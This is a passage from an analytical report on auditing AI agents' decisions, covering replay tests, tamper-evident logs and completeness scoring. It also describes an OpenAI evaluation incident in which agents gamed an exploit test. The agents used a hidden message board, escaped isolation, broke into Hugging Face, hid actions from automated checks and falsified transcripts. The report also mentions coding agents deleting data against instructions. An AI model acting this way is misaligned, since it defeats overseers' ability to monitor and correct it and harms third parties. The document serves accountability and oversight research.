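Reasoning text that omits an influence may still be accurate in what it includes. Zaman and Srivastava argue that a short text must leave out most of a calculation spread across an entire model, and that researchers in many experiments have mistaken this incompleteness for falsehood. To test their argument, they generated 128 responses to each question that came with a hint, and estimated the chance that at least one of several reasoning texts would mention the hint.

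For a hint attributed to a Stanford professor, that chance rose to nearly 90% with 16 attempts on one small model, but stayed below 50% on two others. Extra attempts made little difference when the hint was in metadata or a visual marking. The researchers also found that part of a hint's effect on the answer could pass through the reasoning text even when the text didn't mention the hint, so the text was not just an explanation added afterwards.

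This is a good reason not to dismiss reasoning text, but it doesn't help much with an audit. The researchers knew which hint to look for because they had planted it. An auditor who generates 16 accounts of a refusal, each citing something different, doesn't know which names the real cause.

An auditor can still use the agent's reasoning text as a lead. If the fraud checker wrote that the employer's tax number was unreadable on page 3, someone can check page 3. If it wrote nothing about the applicant's nationality, that is very weak evidence that nationality played no part. The text is most convincing when it sets out an unexpected plan and the logged actions then follow that plan. Ezell and colleagues give the example of an OpenAI agent whose reasoning text contained a plan to cheat in an evaluation by skipping the tests of its code.

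They also cite evidence that penalising a model for writing about cheating can teach it to hide the cheating. An auditor should therefore ask the provider whether it trained the model on the content of its reasoning text. If it did, reasoning text that doesn't mention cheating is weaker evidence that the model didn't cheat.

### Replay

Replaying a decision can show which inputs mattered without relying on the agent's own account. The tester, who might be a court's expert or a deployer, runs the agent many times with the original inputs and many times with one input changed, then compares how often each result occurs.

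Suppose the lender sent the fraud checker a scan with the employer's tax number blurred. The fraud-checking company runs its agent 100 times on that scan and 100 times on a clean copy. The table's figures for the lender's agent are reused from the court's test, which had 100 runs for each version.

| Agent | Input | Result in 100 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud checker | Payslips with blurred number | 83 flags |
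| Fraud checker | Clean copy of the payslips | 6 flags |
| Lender's agent | Fraud flag | 2 approvals |
| Lender's agent | No flag | 90 approvals |

With the blurred scan, the overall chance of approval is 0.83 × 2% + 0.17 × 90%, or about 17%. With the clean copy it is 0.06 × 2% + 0.94 × 90%, or about 85%. This assumes that the payslips affect the lender's agent only through the flag. If the agent also reads the payslips itself, the lender has to rerun both agents together.

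These rates come from many runs, while the applicant's scan was processed only once. Of every 100 runs on the blurred scan, 83 end in a flag. The clean copy would have produced a flag in at most 6 of those, so at least 77 of the 83 flags, or 93%, depended on the blur. A court could reasonably conclude that the blur caused this flag. If the rates had been 60% and 40%, the share of flags that depended on the blur could be anywhere from a third to all of them, and a court deciding whether the blur more likely than not caused the flag would need other evidence.

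Detecting small effects takes far more runs. With 100 runs of each version and results near 50%, a difference of up to about 14 percentage points could easily be due to chance. A tester would need roughly 2,900 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 3.7 points, like the one for religion.

Arcuschin and colleagues got their numbers by running each version of many applications once. That design suits a supervisor looking for a pattern. An average effect of 3.7 points might come from a small effect on every applicant or a decisive effect on a few borderline ones, so an individual applicant still needs a replay of their own case.

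Replay can also test the reasons an agent gives. The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* describes AISI's investigation of agents that had tried to plant malicious code in a real project during a test. AISI gave the model a summary of its actions and let it continue, then edited the summary to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. The model attacked as often as before, justifying this by wrongly concluding that its targets were simulated. Sometimes it agreed that an attack would be harmful and then carried it out. An investigator who had accepted the stated reason might have recommended labeling real targets more clearly, which the replay suggests would not have worked.

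### What replay needs, and how it fails

Ezell and colleagues want investigators to have the same model version and the complete inputs, including the developer's standing instructions, so that they can rerun the agent faithfully. Investigators also need the settings, such as the temperature, which controls how much the output varies, and the random seed, a number that helps to reproduce a particular run. The scaffold also matters because it determines what input the model receives.

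The tester should feed the agent the saved tool responses instead of calling the tools again. If the lender queried the credit bureau today, the applicant's file might include new debts or a record of the refused application. A live rerun could also send the applicant a second refusal letter.

Saved responses don't cover new actions the agent takes when its input is changed. Suppose that removing the fraud flag leads the lender's agent to check the applicant's rent payments, which it didn't do in the original case. The lender has no saved response for that check, so it can use a realistic substitute or ask the rent service for data as of the original date. It should report those runs separately because they rely partly on a guess.

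A retired model is a more serious problem. Running the saved inputs on its successor gives at best a hint about the original decision. A provider may also change a model without changing its name, as Young suspected with DeepSeek-R1. Some customers have agreements that stop the provider from storing their data, so the lender's own copy of the inputs may be the only one.

Before changing anything, the tester should rerun the original case. If the agent refuses the loan in 95 of 100 runs, the set-up is probably close enough to the original. If it approves the loan in 70, the original refusal may have been due to chance, or the model or its inputs may have changed, and the reruns alone can't show which.

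The lender should therefore run the replay soon after a complaint and keep the results. It could also ask its provider to give notice before withdrawing a model, so that the lender can finish replays for open disputes.

### Are authorisation limits enough?

Solozobov argues that audits should avoid most of these difficulties by checking only whether each step stayed within its authorisation limits, meaning the inputs, permissions and policies that fixed what the agent could do. He thinks trying to reconstruct a model's reasoning confuses governance with explanation. A neural network doesn't keep a list of the alternatives it considered, so a log can't include one.

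His position is strongest when the dispute is about whether the agent had the power to make the decision. If the lender's policy required human review and nobody reviewed the refusal, the refusal broke the policy whatever the agent's reasons were. People can check such limits, and a plausible explanation from the model doesn't change the result. This approach serves the supervisor and the lender well.

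But the limits are often missing too, as they were from the public record of the three coding incidents described earlier. Solozobov's scoring method still gives a full point for the agent's unreadable reasoning, on the grounds that the limits take its place. Each incident scores 4 out of 7 for completeness (57%), but would score 3 out of 7 (43%) without that point.

The approach is also weak when an agent misuses discretion it was given. An agent with authority to refuse any loan up to 10,000 euros could refuse people because of their religion without exceeding its permissions. The lender could add a ban on discrimination to the limits, but to check whether the agent obeyed it, someone would have to find out whether religion changed the results, which is again the question about inputs.

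The law on explanation also requires more, since European applicants can demand an account of how a system used their data and American lenders must give the main reasons for a refusal. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) offers a justification for such rules, arguing that people can recognise power over them as rightful only if they get reasons they can understand and evaluate. An applicant who is told only that the agent was authorised to refuse them learns nothing they could correct. The argument is strongest for decisions about people and much weaker when an agent deletes a company's own test files, because the owner then mostly needs to know who allowed it and how to stop it happening again.

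Ezell and colleagues have the better case when the aim is to find and fix a fault. An engineer who knows only that an agent had permission to delete a database can't tell whether it misread an error message, followed a hidden instruction or chose a reckless repair. Reasoning text can narrow down the possibilities, though Ezell and colleagues accept that it doesn't always match what produced the action. Their approach will become less useful if models write down less of their reasoning. Winter (2026) argues in *Suspicious Minds* that developers should not make AI more capable in ways that make it harder for people to scrutinise.

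Solozobov is right that an audit can do without the model's inner workings, but it can still cover more than authorisation limits. Legal questions mostly concern which facts made a difference to a decision, and auditors can often establish that by replaying the decision without looking inside the model.

For the refused loan, the lender should check the limits first because that takes the least work. If the refusal broke the lender's own policy, the lender can have a person reconsider the application straight away. If the applicant still wants to know what went wrong, the checker's reasoning text may suggest which page to replace with a clean copy, and the fraud-checking company can run the replay while it still has the model.

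## Testing whether the record is complete, unaltered and enough

A replay of the refused loan proves little if someone has edited the saved payslips or if the log leaves out a step. Before relying on the lender's record, an auditor should check that it is complete, unaltered and sufficient to answer the auditor's question. These checks need different methods, and a log can pass one but fail another.

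### How a hash chain exposes changes

The simplest protection is append-only storage, which lets software add entries but not change or delete them. However, someone with administrator access can switch that restriction off. A hash chain makes changes visible, though it doesn't prevent them. Each entry includes a fingerprint of the entry before it, calculated by hashing, like the file fingerprints described earlier.

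Here is a chain of three entries for the loan, with invented fingerprints shortened to four characters.

| Entry | Content | Fingerprint of previous entry | Own fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sent payslips to fraud checker | none | 7c1e |
| 2 | Received fraud flag | 7c1e | b40a |
| 3 | Refused loan | b40a | 29f3 |

The fingerprint of entry 2 depends on its content and the code 7c1e. If someone changes the content to "Received clean result", the fingerprint might become e856, but entry 3 still contains b40a. If someone deletes entry 2, entry 3 refers to an entry that no longer exists. An auditor can find either change by recalculating the fingerprints from the first entry. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a permission system for agents that also numbers the entries, so an auditor can distinguish a gap in the sequence from an edited entry.

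A forger who can rewrite the whole log can hide a change to entry 2 by recalculating every fingerprint from that entry on. Signatures prevent this because a forger without the secret key can't sign the new entries.

*Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) tested ten-entry logs protected by a related method, in which nobody can calculate a valid fingerprint without a secret key. It altered the logs in five ways, 100 times each: changing a field, removing the middle entry, swapping the first two entries, inserting a random fingerprint, and forging an entry together with the link to it. The check caught all 500 alterations. Tallam also reports that tamper checks worked as designed in a trial implementation.

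Those 500 trials did not include deleting the last entry, which is the easiest alteration to hide. If someone removes entry 3 from the loan's chain, the other two entries still match and their signatures are still valid, but the record of the refusal is gone. To detect the deletion, the auditor needs a copy of the latest fingerprint from a source outside the chain.

Another drawback of keyed fingerprints for outsiders is that anyone who can check them also has the secret needed to forge them. With digital signatures, the lender can safely give its supervisor the public key, because that key can't be used to forge signatures.

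Nian and colleagues grade the protection of a log on four levels:

- Level 0: anyone with access can change entries without detection.
- Level 1: the log is append-only.
- Level 2: a hash chain links the entries.
- Level 3: entries, or batches of them, carry digital signatures that outsiders can check without relying on the original system.

Only two of the approaches they reviewed offered any cryptographic protection. Avoiding delay is not a good reason to leave it out. Nian and colleagues put a Level 3 checkpoint between a model and its tools and measured 1,000 calls in a row. The median delay, including a policy check, was 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of calls were delayed by no more than 23.1 milliseconds. Five tool calls would add about 0.04 seconds to the lender's 40-second decision. The researchers were testing their own tool, but even a delay ten times as long would add only about 0.4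 seconds.

### Why the agent must not hold the key

If the loan agent held the signing key, it could replace the entry for the fraud flag and sign the new version. An attacker who took control of the agent through hidden instructions in a document could do the same. A separate service should therefore hold the key, sign each entry as it arrives and refuse to sign replacements. In aiAuthZ, the software that runs the agent holds neither the keys nor the policy.

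An agent that writes its own entries could still send the service a false one to sign. The scaffold should write the entries instead, based on the tool calls it handles.

The lender may also want to change the log. If its staff control the signing service, they can rewrite the chain from the beginning and sign it again, and the supervisor will find nothing wrong with it. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that when the operator controls an append-only log, everyone else still has to trust the operator.

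The usual remedy is for the lender to regularly send the latest fingerprint to an outside party, such as a public timestamping service. The lender can't later produce a different history that matches that fingerprint. If it sends one every night, its staff could rewrite only the current day's entries.

When privacy law requires the lender to delete payslips, aiAuthZ lets it do so without breaking the hash chain, because the chain covers only a fingerprint of the private content. The system records the erasure as a new entry, so an auditor can see that the lender once held the payslips and when it deleted them.

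### What a valid signature leaves open

None of these methods can reveal an event that nobody recorded. Suppose the loan agent called the fraud checker twice, getting a clean result and then a flag, and only the second call was logged. The chain would still be unbroken and every signature valid, because the first call was never added to the chain. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) explicitly excludes completeness from the goals of its tamper-evident recorder.

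Zhao proves the general point by comparing two possible histories that produce the same log. In the loan example, the agent called the checker once in one history, and in the other it called the checker twice but logged only one call. Nobody can tell from the log alone which happened. If the lender had a rule against repeating fraud checks until one came back positive, an auditor could not confirm from this log that the agent had obeyed it.

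A violation is easier to prove than compliance. One genuine record of an unreviewed refusal can show that the lender broke its policy, provided the log of human reviews is complete. Showing that the lender never broke it requires evidence covering every refusal.

*An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) sets out what each kind of evidence supports, what assumptions it depends on and what it can't establish. This table condenses part of the model.

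| Evidence | What it supports | What it assumes | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fingerprint | The record has not changed since someone took the fingerprint | The original record is still available | That the record is true or complete |
| Signature | A particular key signed the record | The key is secure and belongs to the right person or system | That the signer was honest |
| Outside timestamp | The record existed by a certain time | The timestamping service is independent | When the event itself happened |
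| Log entry | The event passed through the logging software | The agent can't bypass that software | That every event did so |
| Check against expected events | The expected entries are there | Someone defined them without relying on the agent | Whether anything unexpected happened |

Brömme hasn't tested the model on a working system, but these limits follow from how the methods work.

### Comparing the log with a second record

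To find missing entries, an auditor needs a record that the agent's own software didn't write. Financial auditors similarly ask outside parties to confirm what is in a company's books.

*Hearsay* (2026) applies the idea to agents. The software that runs an agent has to send requests to a model and receive replies, so a separate process can keep its own log of that traffic. A program then compares this log with the agent's own. The agent's software left out anything that appears only in the outside log, and invented or rewrote anything that appears only in the agent's log.

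According to Zhao, a hash chain over the software's own log caught none of 28 planted omissions and fabrications, while automatically comparing that log with the outside log caught all 28. The automatic comparison is essential, because just giving readers the outside log did not help them answer questions about what the agent had done. Much of what they cited from the outside log was the agent's own words, which show what the agent wrote but not whether it was true.

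A mismatch also needs investigating before anyone draws conclusions from it. In one of Zhao's examples, an agent's signed log lists three emails with attachments, but the company's mail gateway delivered four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route that wasn't logged, the log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the account.

Brömme suggests a simple measure of how much is missing:

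C = M / N

C is M/N, where N is the number of events that should have been recorded and M is the number of those with a valid entry. Suppose the fraud-checking company's invoices list 189 flags for the month, but the lender's log contains only 180 of them. C is then 180/189, or about 95%. A supervisor who sampled from the lender's log could not pick any of the nine missing cases.

N has to come from outside the log, in this case from the invoices. If the lender counted the flags in its own log, N would be 180 and C would be 100%, however many flags were missing.

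Even a genuine 100% covers only expected events, so it would not reveal that the agent had also sent the payslips to an unknown address. To catch that, the lender would need to route all the agent's outgoing traffic through a gateway that keeps its own record, and make sure the agent cannot send data any other way. A different team should run the gateway. A small lender without a second team could use an outside audit service or give an independent observer read-only access, as Brömme suggests.

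### Scoring three coding incidents

A complete and unaltered log can still lack a fact needed to answer a question. Solozobov has tried to measure how much of a decision can be reconstructed from the surviving evidence, and applied the measure to the three coding-agent incidents described earlier.

Replit's assistant deleted the database despite explicit instructions not to make such changes. The command in Cursor deletes a user's entire home directory. At DataTalks.Club, Anthropic's Claude Code deleted a course platform with two and a half years of students' work, which the operator restored from backups.

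Solozobov's software scores seven properties, because it combines who acted and on whose authority into one. Each property gets a weight w between 0 and 1, and the completeness of the record is the average:

completeness = (w₁ + w₂ + … + w₇) / 7

A property gets 1 if the evidence fully establishes it and 0 if it is missing. Partial evidence gets a confidence value, 0.5 by default. Reasoning that nobody can read counts as "opaque" and gets 1. The public evidence has the same profile for all three incidents.

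| Property | Public evidence | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Who acted, and on whose authority | Full | 1 |
| What the agent did | Full | 1 |
| What inputs it had | Partial | 0.5 |
| What state it left the system in | Partial | 0.5 |
| Which policy applied | Missing | 0 |
| What permissions and settings it had | Missing | 0 |
| How the model reasoned | Opaque | 1 |

The weights add up to 4, which gives each incident the score of 4/7 (57.1%) mentioned earlier. Solozobov's *Property-Level Reconstructability of Agent Decisions* counts opaque reasoning as zero and gives the Replit incident 3/7 (42.9%).

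The default confidence value of 0.5 for partial evidence matters just as much. Each incident would score 43% with a value of 0, and 71% with a value of 1, even with the full point for opaque reasoning. Full marks for authority also seem generous, because no public record shows what rules authorised the deletion.

The sources vary widely in quality. Replit responded officially, the AI Incident Database has a curated entry on DataTalks.Club, and the Cursor case rests on an anonymous forum post. A measure that scores all three the same is too coarse to help an investigator decide which account to trust.

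Solozobov argues that Replit's response supports his reading of the incident. The company announced rollback windows, narrower permissions and checks on deployment, and he takes each as a sign that the original evidence had a gap. This inference is weak, because the measures mostly prevent or undo damage. A rollback, for example, restores the database but doesn't show who allowed the agent to delete it.

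### The 140 synthetic scenarios

Solozobov also ran his software on 140 scenarios he generated himself, 20 for each kind of system. "Within one system" means the agents run entirely within software that produces structured logs, while "across systems" means they also use outside tools or services.

| Kind of system | Within one system | Across systems |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based, no agent | 100% | – |
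| Agent whose actions a person approves | 94.3% | 79.3% |
| Single agent with tools | 85.0% | 71.1% |
| Several agents working together | 67.5% | 53.6% |

All of these scores include the full point for opaque reasoning. Without it, each would drop by 14.3 percentage points, to 85.7% for the rule-based system, 80.0% for the human-approved agent within one system, and 39.3% for several agents across systems. The rule-based system would lose the point even though an auditor could read its rules.

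The scenarios can't confirm that evidence gets worse as more agents and systems take part, or that human approval helps by leaving a record of who agreed to what, though both are plausible. Solozobov wrote both the program that generated the scenarios and the rules that scored them, and he acknowledges that the rules build in the weaknesses he expected to find. The 95% confidence interval for human-approved agents within one system runs from 94.3% to 94.3%, so all 20 scenarios evidently got the same score. A fixed rule would produce that result, but it would be unexpected from 20 real deployments.

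The refused loan most resembles the worst case, in which several agents work across systems. Nobody has calibrated the weights against real cases, so we can't conclude that the loan's log is 53.6% complete.

### When the presence of a log passes for proof

Solozobov used the same scenarios to test the container fallacy, the assumption that having a log means having the answer. He imagined an auditor who accepts a record as sufficient if it exists in the right format. He then compared that verdict with the share of scenarios in which the evidence fully established a related property. The difference is the overclaim. The table gives four of his six numerical comparisons.

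| Record that exists | Property the auditor assumes it settles | Fully established | Overclaim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log of an agent's reasoning and steps | Who acted, and on whose authority | 19.3% | 80.7 points |
| Log of a firewall that checks tool calls | What state the agent left the system in | 54.3% | 45.7 points |
| Map of how data moved through a workflow | Which policy applied | 72.9% | 27.1 points |
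| Signed grants of authority | What the agent actually did | 76.4% | 23.6 points |

The largest figure depends on treating partial evidence as no evidence. In another 52.1% of scenarios, the evidence partly established who acted and on whose authority, so an auditor who accepted partial evidence would overclaim by only 28.6 points. The direction of the error is more believable than its size, because a signed grant shows what an agent was allowed to do but not what it did next.

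The follow-up *DEMM-Bench* measures the fallacy under more controlled conditions. Solozobov made eight versions of each of eight kinds of record, one complete and seven damaged in a known way, such as by removing the policy or making the identities conflict. A rule that accepted any signed or chained ledger was wrong in 50% of the 64 cases, while the rule that accepted any trace was wrong in 75%. The ledger rule's errors included all eight cases with the policy removed.

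These rates are high partly because only eight of the 64 cases were sufficient, so calling every case sufficient would have been wrong 87.5% of the time. Two stricter rules made no overclaims. One required four kinds of document, and the other checked each record against the rules of its own format. Solozobov's own scoring method also made no overclaims, but it classified only 56.25% of individual properties correctly.

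Solozobov built the DEMM-Bench cases himself, and the correct answers come from his rules about what he had removed, so the benchmark is not independent validation. He also compared six vendors' formats and found that completeness ranged from 42.9% to 85.7%, but he used made-up examples and classified the results alone. Nobody else appears to have tested the scores on real decisions labelled by independent people. Until someone does, a lender shouldn't use 57% or any other score as a pass mark.

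### A drill with real questions

A lender can test its records more directly by trying to answer questions from them. Solozobov's model has five levels of maturity, and the fourth requires a company to test its evidence against a set of questions. A drill for the loan agent could work like this:

1. Write down the questions as the supervisor, the court, the applicant and the lender would ask them, and decide what would count as an answer.
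2. Draw 60 past decisions at random from a list that doesn't come from the log, such as the applications received by the website. Add some harder cases, including false flags, repeated tool calls and decisions close to the end of the retention period.
3. Give the records to an outsider who had no part in building the agent. Don't let staff help, because they may fill gaps from memory.
4. Ask the outsider to answer each question and cite an entry for every fact, or to name the fact that is missing.
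5. Grade each answer by the weakest property it needs.

The last step matters because an average can hide a gap that makes the question unanswerable. Answering the supervisor's question about the loan requires six properties, and the lender's log contains five of them. The average is 83%, but the supervisor cannot answer the question without the policy version, so the right grade is "missing". Solozobov likewise rates a deployment's overall maturity by its weakest relevant property, although his completeness formula lets strong properties make up for weak ones.

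If the outsider can answer every question for all 60 random cases, the share of decisions with a gap is probably below 5%. Checking one case is enough to reveal a field that is missing from every entry, so the lender would have discovered the missing policy version on the first case.

An outsider can also be confidently wrong. To catch this, the lender can mix in staged decisions whose facts it already knows. Zhao proposes a stricter test in which testers plant violations, keep a full reference copy of the log, then delete fields or whole records and re-sign the shortened log. They would count correct verdicts, correct statements that the record is insufficient, and false accusations, and time each check. Nobody has yet reported running this test, but a lender could try it on a copy of its own log.

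Timing the simpler drill is useful too. Solozobov associates manual searches with delays of days or weeks, and purpose-built records with minutes or hours. An answer that takes five weeks to assemble would miss the GDPR's usual one-month deadline. The lender should repeat the drill whenever it changes its model, its logging or its fraud-checking company.

### What survives when logs are missing

If a log is gone, an investigator should first look for the same facts elsewhere. For the loan, the credit bureau may have a record of the query, the fraud-checking company may have the payslips and the flag, and the applicant has the refusal letter. These might be enough to show what happened and when, but they are unlikely to include the lender's policy.

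Nian and colleagues tested a way to work out which agent wrote each part of a text when only the text survives. As an agent writes, its choice of words follows a slight statistical pattern set by a secret key. An auditor with the keys can search the text for each agent's pattern and for the points where one pattern changes to another.

In groups of four to six agents, the method attributed 82% to 87% of the tokens (words or parts of words) to the right agent. The passages it identified overlapped with the true ones by 81% to 84%. It also recovered the order of the agents' passages, with a similarity score of 0.91 to 0.95 out of 1.

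When the researchers removed all the agents' identifiers, attribution fell to between 21.51% and 24.45%, compared with 0% to 4.17% for the baseline methods. These figures are hard to interpret. If they are simple accuracy rates, the researchers' method did little better than chance, since guessing at random among four to six agents would be right 17% to 25% of the time. But the baselines scored far below chance, which suggests that the measure is stricter than simple accuracy.

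Even at its best, the method can't determine whether an action complied with a policy, and it can't repair an altered record. It might show that the fraud checker wrote "these payslips appear forged" in a report, but not which page the checker had misread. It also works only if the companies set up the patterns and kept the keys before anything went wrong. A lender that can prepare in advance would do better to keep a second copy of its log with someone else.

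## How much each party should be allowed to see

A second copy of the log protects the evidence, but each extra copy or reader makes it more likely that someone's payslips will leak. Someone entitled to ask about a decision therefore shouldn't automatically be allowed to read everything on file about it.

### Five levels of access

The table runs from the least access to the most, using the refused loan.

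| Level | What the party gets | Who might need it, and why |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoned answer | An explanation, with the facts behind it | The applicant, to learn what the lender held against them |
| Redacted record | The relevant entries, without secrets or other people's data | An ombudsman or insurer, to check whether anyone reviewed the refusal |
| Full record in a controlled setting | Everything on file, but only on the company's premises or equipment | The supervisor or an auditor, to check that the log is complete |
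| Ability to rerun the system | The saved inputs and the same model and scaffold | A court's expert, to test whether the flag changed the result |
| Access to the model's internals | The numbers inside the model and the calculations it makes with them | The checker's developer or outside researchers, to find out why it misreads scans |

Each party should get the lowest level of access that still answers its question. The supervisor doesn't need to see the payslips to find out whether the refusal required human review, and the court can find out whether the flag caused the refusal without access to the model's internals.

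An answer that nobody can check may not be enough. If the lender has already given one applicant a false reason, the supervisor can't rely on a letter from the lender to settle the next complaint, so it should be able to move up to the next level of access. The supervisor shouldn't have to prove wrongdoing first, because the proof may be in the records it wants to see.

Someone who questions an AI agent's decision can have an expert examine the agent for them. For example, an applicant may ask whether a clean scan would have changed their result. Only a rerun can show this, but the expert can do it and report the outcome. The applicant gets a reasoned answer without handling the software, but has to trust the expert.

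A higher level of access doesn't always include the lower ones. Anyone can download an open-weight model and study its internals without learning anything about this refusal. An investigator should therefore ask for records, reruns and internals separately.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 shows how much outsiders can establish at one of these levels. The company was using a set of tasks called ExploitGym to test how well its models could exploit software flaws. To measure their full abilities, it ran the models without some of the safeguards used in its public products. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from each other and from the internet, but they shared an internal server that supplied software packages.

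In its technical report, OpenAI traces the trouble to May, when agents in training began leaving notes for each other on that server. On 26 June, agents gained administrator control of it. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. Responders linked the activity to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call staff advised them there was no need to stop it. The server failed on 4 July. OpenAI replaced it and resumed the tests on 7 July.

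A day later, agents had found a new way to leave messages and to reach the internet. They then found login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed online. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into the company's production systems and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July to ask whether the attack had affected its data. On 20 July, OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible, and it said so publicly the next day.

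### The terms of the outside investigation

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit that studies AI safety, to examine how the agents had behaved. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms. Two METR employees and one from Redwood worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits. METR took no fee, but it used about $400,000 in free API credits for running OpenAI's models.

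OpenAI set the dates that the researchers could examine, 26 June to 13 July. The two sides agreed on seven questions, the last at OpenAI's request. METR could describe the general scope and terms of its work, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information from the published report.

| Agreed question | METR's answer |
|---|---|
| Which models took part? | An unreleased research model ran about 95% of the agents, and GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, about 5% |
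| What were their instructions? | To solve ExploitGym tasks using only a specified flaw |
| What did they do? | About 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack |
| What was their reasoning? | Often that the attack was out of bounds but could help them and other agents pass the test |
| Did they conceal their actions? | Yes, mainly from automated checks and rarely from people |
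| Did they collaborate? | Yes, in large projects in which some agents assigned work to others |
| Did the test contribute? | Yes, because many of the tasks were impossible, which led agents to look for ways to cheat |

The investigation also corrected the first explanation of the attack, reported by The Decoder in July, that the agents broke in to steal the test's solutions. METR found that within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the answers. According to their reasoning text, they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked. They expected it to also check how they had obtained each answer, though OpenAI's version of the test had no such check.

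The difference matters for prevention because a company that believed the first explanation might have only hidden the answers better. Hugging Face could see from its own logs what the agents took, but not why. Reasoning text can mislead, as earlier examples showed, but here the researchers could compare it with thousands of messages and with what the agents did next.

### How complete the evidence was

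By the end of the first visit, the researchers had about 285 transcripts, each recording one agent's reasoning and actions. OpenAI had selected them by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the second visit, the researchers drew 100 messages at random from the message board. Fifteen concerned the attack, and the researchers could at first match only three of those to a transcript. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

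For the third visit, OpenAI supplied about 1,200 transcripts, some of which the researchers already had. It chose them with a simple search that METR could understand and check. The final evidence included about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. In a new random sample of 100 messages, the researchers traced 99 to the agents that had probably written them.

Access to "the full record" is therefore of little use unless the people given access can check that it is complete. OpenAI seems to have selected the first transcripts in good faith, but they left out most of the activity. A lender could make the same mistake by giving its supervisor only the files that contain the words "fraud flag".

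The researchers discovered only on their third visit that agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts, affecting about 7% of the set, or at least 96 transcripts. Every case they found was a small and obvious test, but they couldn't rule out subtler changes. So even raw transcripts, like other logs, need to be checked against an outside record. In October METR called for companies to treat the tools that record agents' behaviour as security-critical.

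Three people could not read 1,300 transcripts in six days, since many ran to millions of tokens. They delegated most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. The agents wrote more than a thousand pages, but they overlooked a large amount of data for one chart, reported nonexistent differences between two datasets, and described a plainly deceptive act in a way that hid the deception. METR spot-checked what it could but acknowledges that it might not have noticed if the model had lied. It also says it could not have done the work in the time available without AI.

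Using another company's model would have been a better safeguard, but OpenAI might reasonably refuse to send its transcripts to a competitor. An open-weight model running on OpenAI's own computers would avoid that problem. It might be less capable, but it could at least recheck a sample of the findings.

### What the terms left out

The agreement excluded several questions that an outsider might think more important than the seven. METR could not examine whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or how training had produced the behaviour. The agreement also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned fixes.

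The researchers had the full record in a controlled setting, or something close to it, but they couldn't rerun the model that mattered most. OpenAI had encrypted that research model and withdrawn it even from its own researchers. This was a sensible precaution against another attack, but it prevented the most direct test of what the model would have done if, for example, every task had been possible. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes an earlier exercise in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models.

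The seven questions leave a larger gap if the aim is accountability in Bovens's sense. They concern the agents and the test, but OpenAI is the actor that owes an explanation. A forum judging the company would want to know why its staff let the evaluation continue on 27 June, who made that choice, and what they knew. OpenAI discloses the advice in its report, but METR did not see that report before publication and had no mandate to check it. Forlini notes that the report also leaves out the exact prompt OpenAI gave the agents.

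In online comments on METR's report, several readers argued that these terms were too narrow for the investigation to count as independent, because OpenAI had chosen a short period although the trouble began earlier and continued later, and because the analysis relied on a model that had taken part. One critic argued that no other industry would call such a report independent, since OpenAI could redact it and decline to invite METR next time. Another thought METR should have publicly withdrawn once it was clear that agents had begun coordinating before the period it could examine. Other readers pointed out that OpenAI had twice invited the researchers back to fill gaps in the data, and that an account from the company alone would have been worse.

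METR had addressed part of this criticism in the report. It did not want to discourage companies from voluntarily sharing information about incidents, and it says this concern influenced judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. It stands by its conclusions on the seven questions.

METR's concern is reasonable, because a company that regrets giving investigators access may refuse it after the next incident. But the admission also supports the critics' main point. An investigator who depends on an invitation has a reason to be lenient, whereas a regulator with a legal right to the evidence can ask again even if the company disliked the first investigation. METR's report is good evidence of what the agents did in that week of July but very little evidence of how well OpenAI managed them. METR has been careful about this distinction before, saying in *Clarifying METR's auditing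 role* that it had not intended to claim that it had audited anything.

### Access like an employee's

In July, METR had already described what a thorough investigation of an incident would need. According to The Decoder, METR wanted investigators to interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour, in addition to using transcripts and reruns. They might also remove parts of the training data and retrain the model to see whether the behaviour disappeared. This would be the strongest test of whether training caused the behaviour, but it would be very expensive.

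In October, METR published a broader proposal, *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, which covers all of a developer's internal use of AI. Assessors would analyse the company's incidents and examine whether training might be hiding worse behaviour, whether its agents could do serious harm undetected, and how much AI is speeding up its research.

For some of this work, METR wants outsiders to have roughly the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying the same questions. This would include training code and the company's simulation tools, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that METR also wants private interviews with staff, prompt publication, and disclosure of any redactions or limits on access.

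Anthropic announced an arrangement of this kind the next day. Six METR employees received company laptops, office space and access to internal systems, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public without revealing the redacted material. Other assessors get less. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's permission to publish.

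The terms OpenAI announced in November for four assessors are more restrictive. OpenAI acknowledged that METR's work would be less extensive than METR had proposed. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, will spend four months inside the company, but OpenAI will choose which staff it can speak to and may withhold information for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons. Another assessor, Goodfire, is supposed to get "deep access" to OpenAI's models and systems so that it can use tools to study the models' internals. Mother Jones found no explanation of that phrase.

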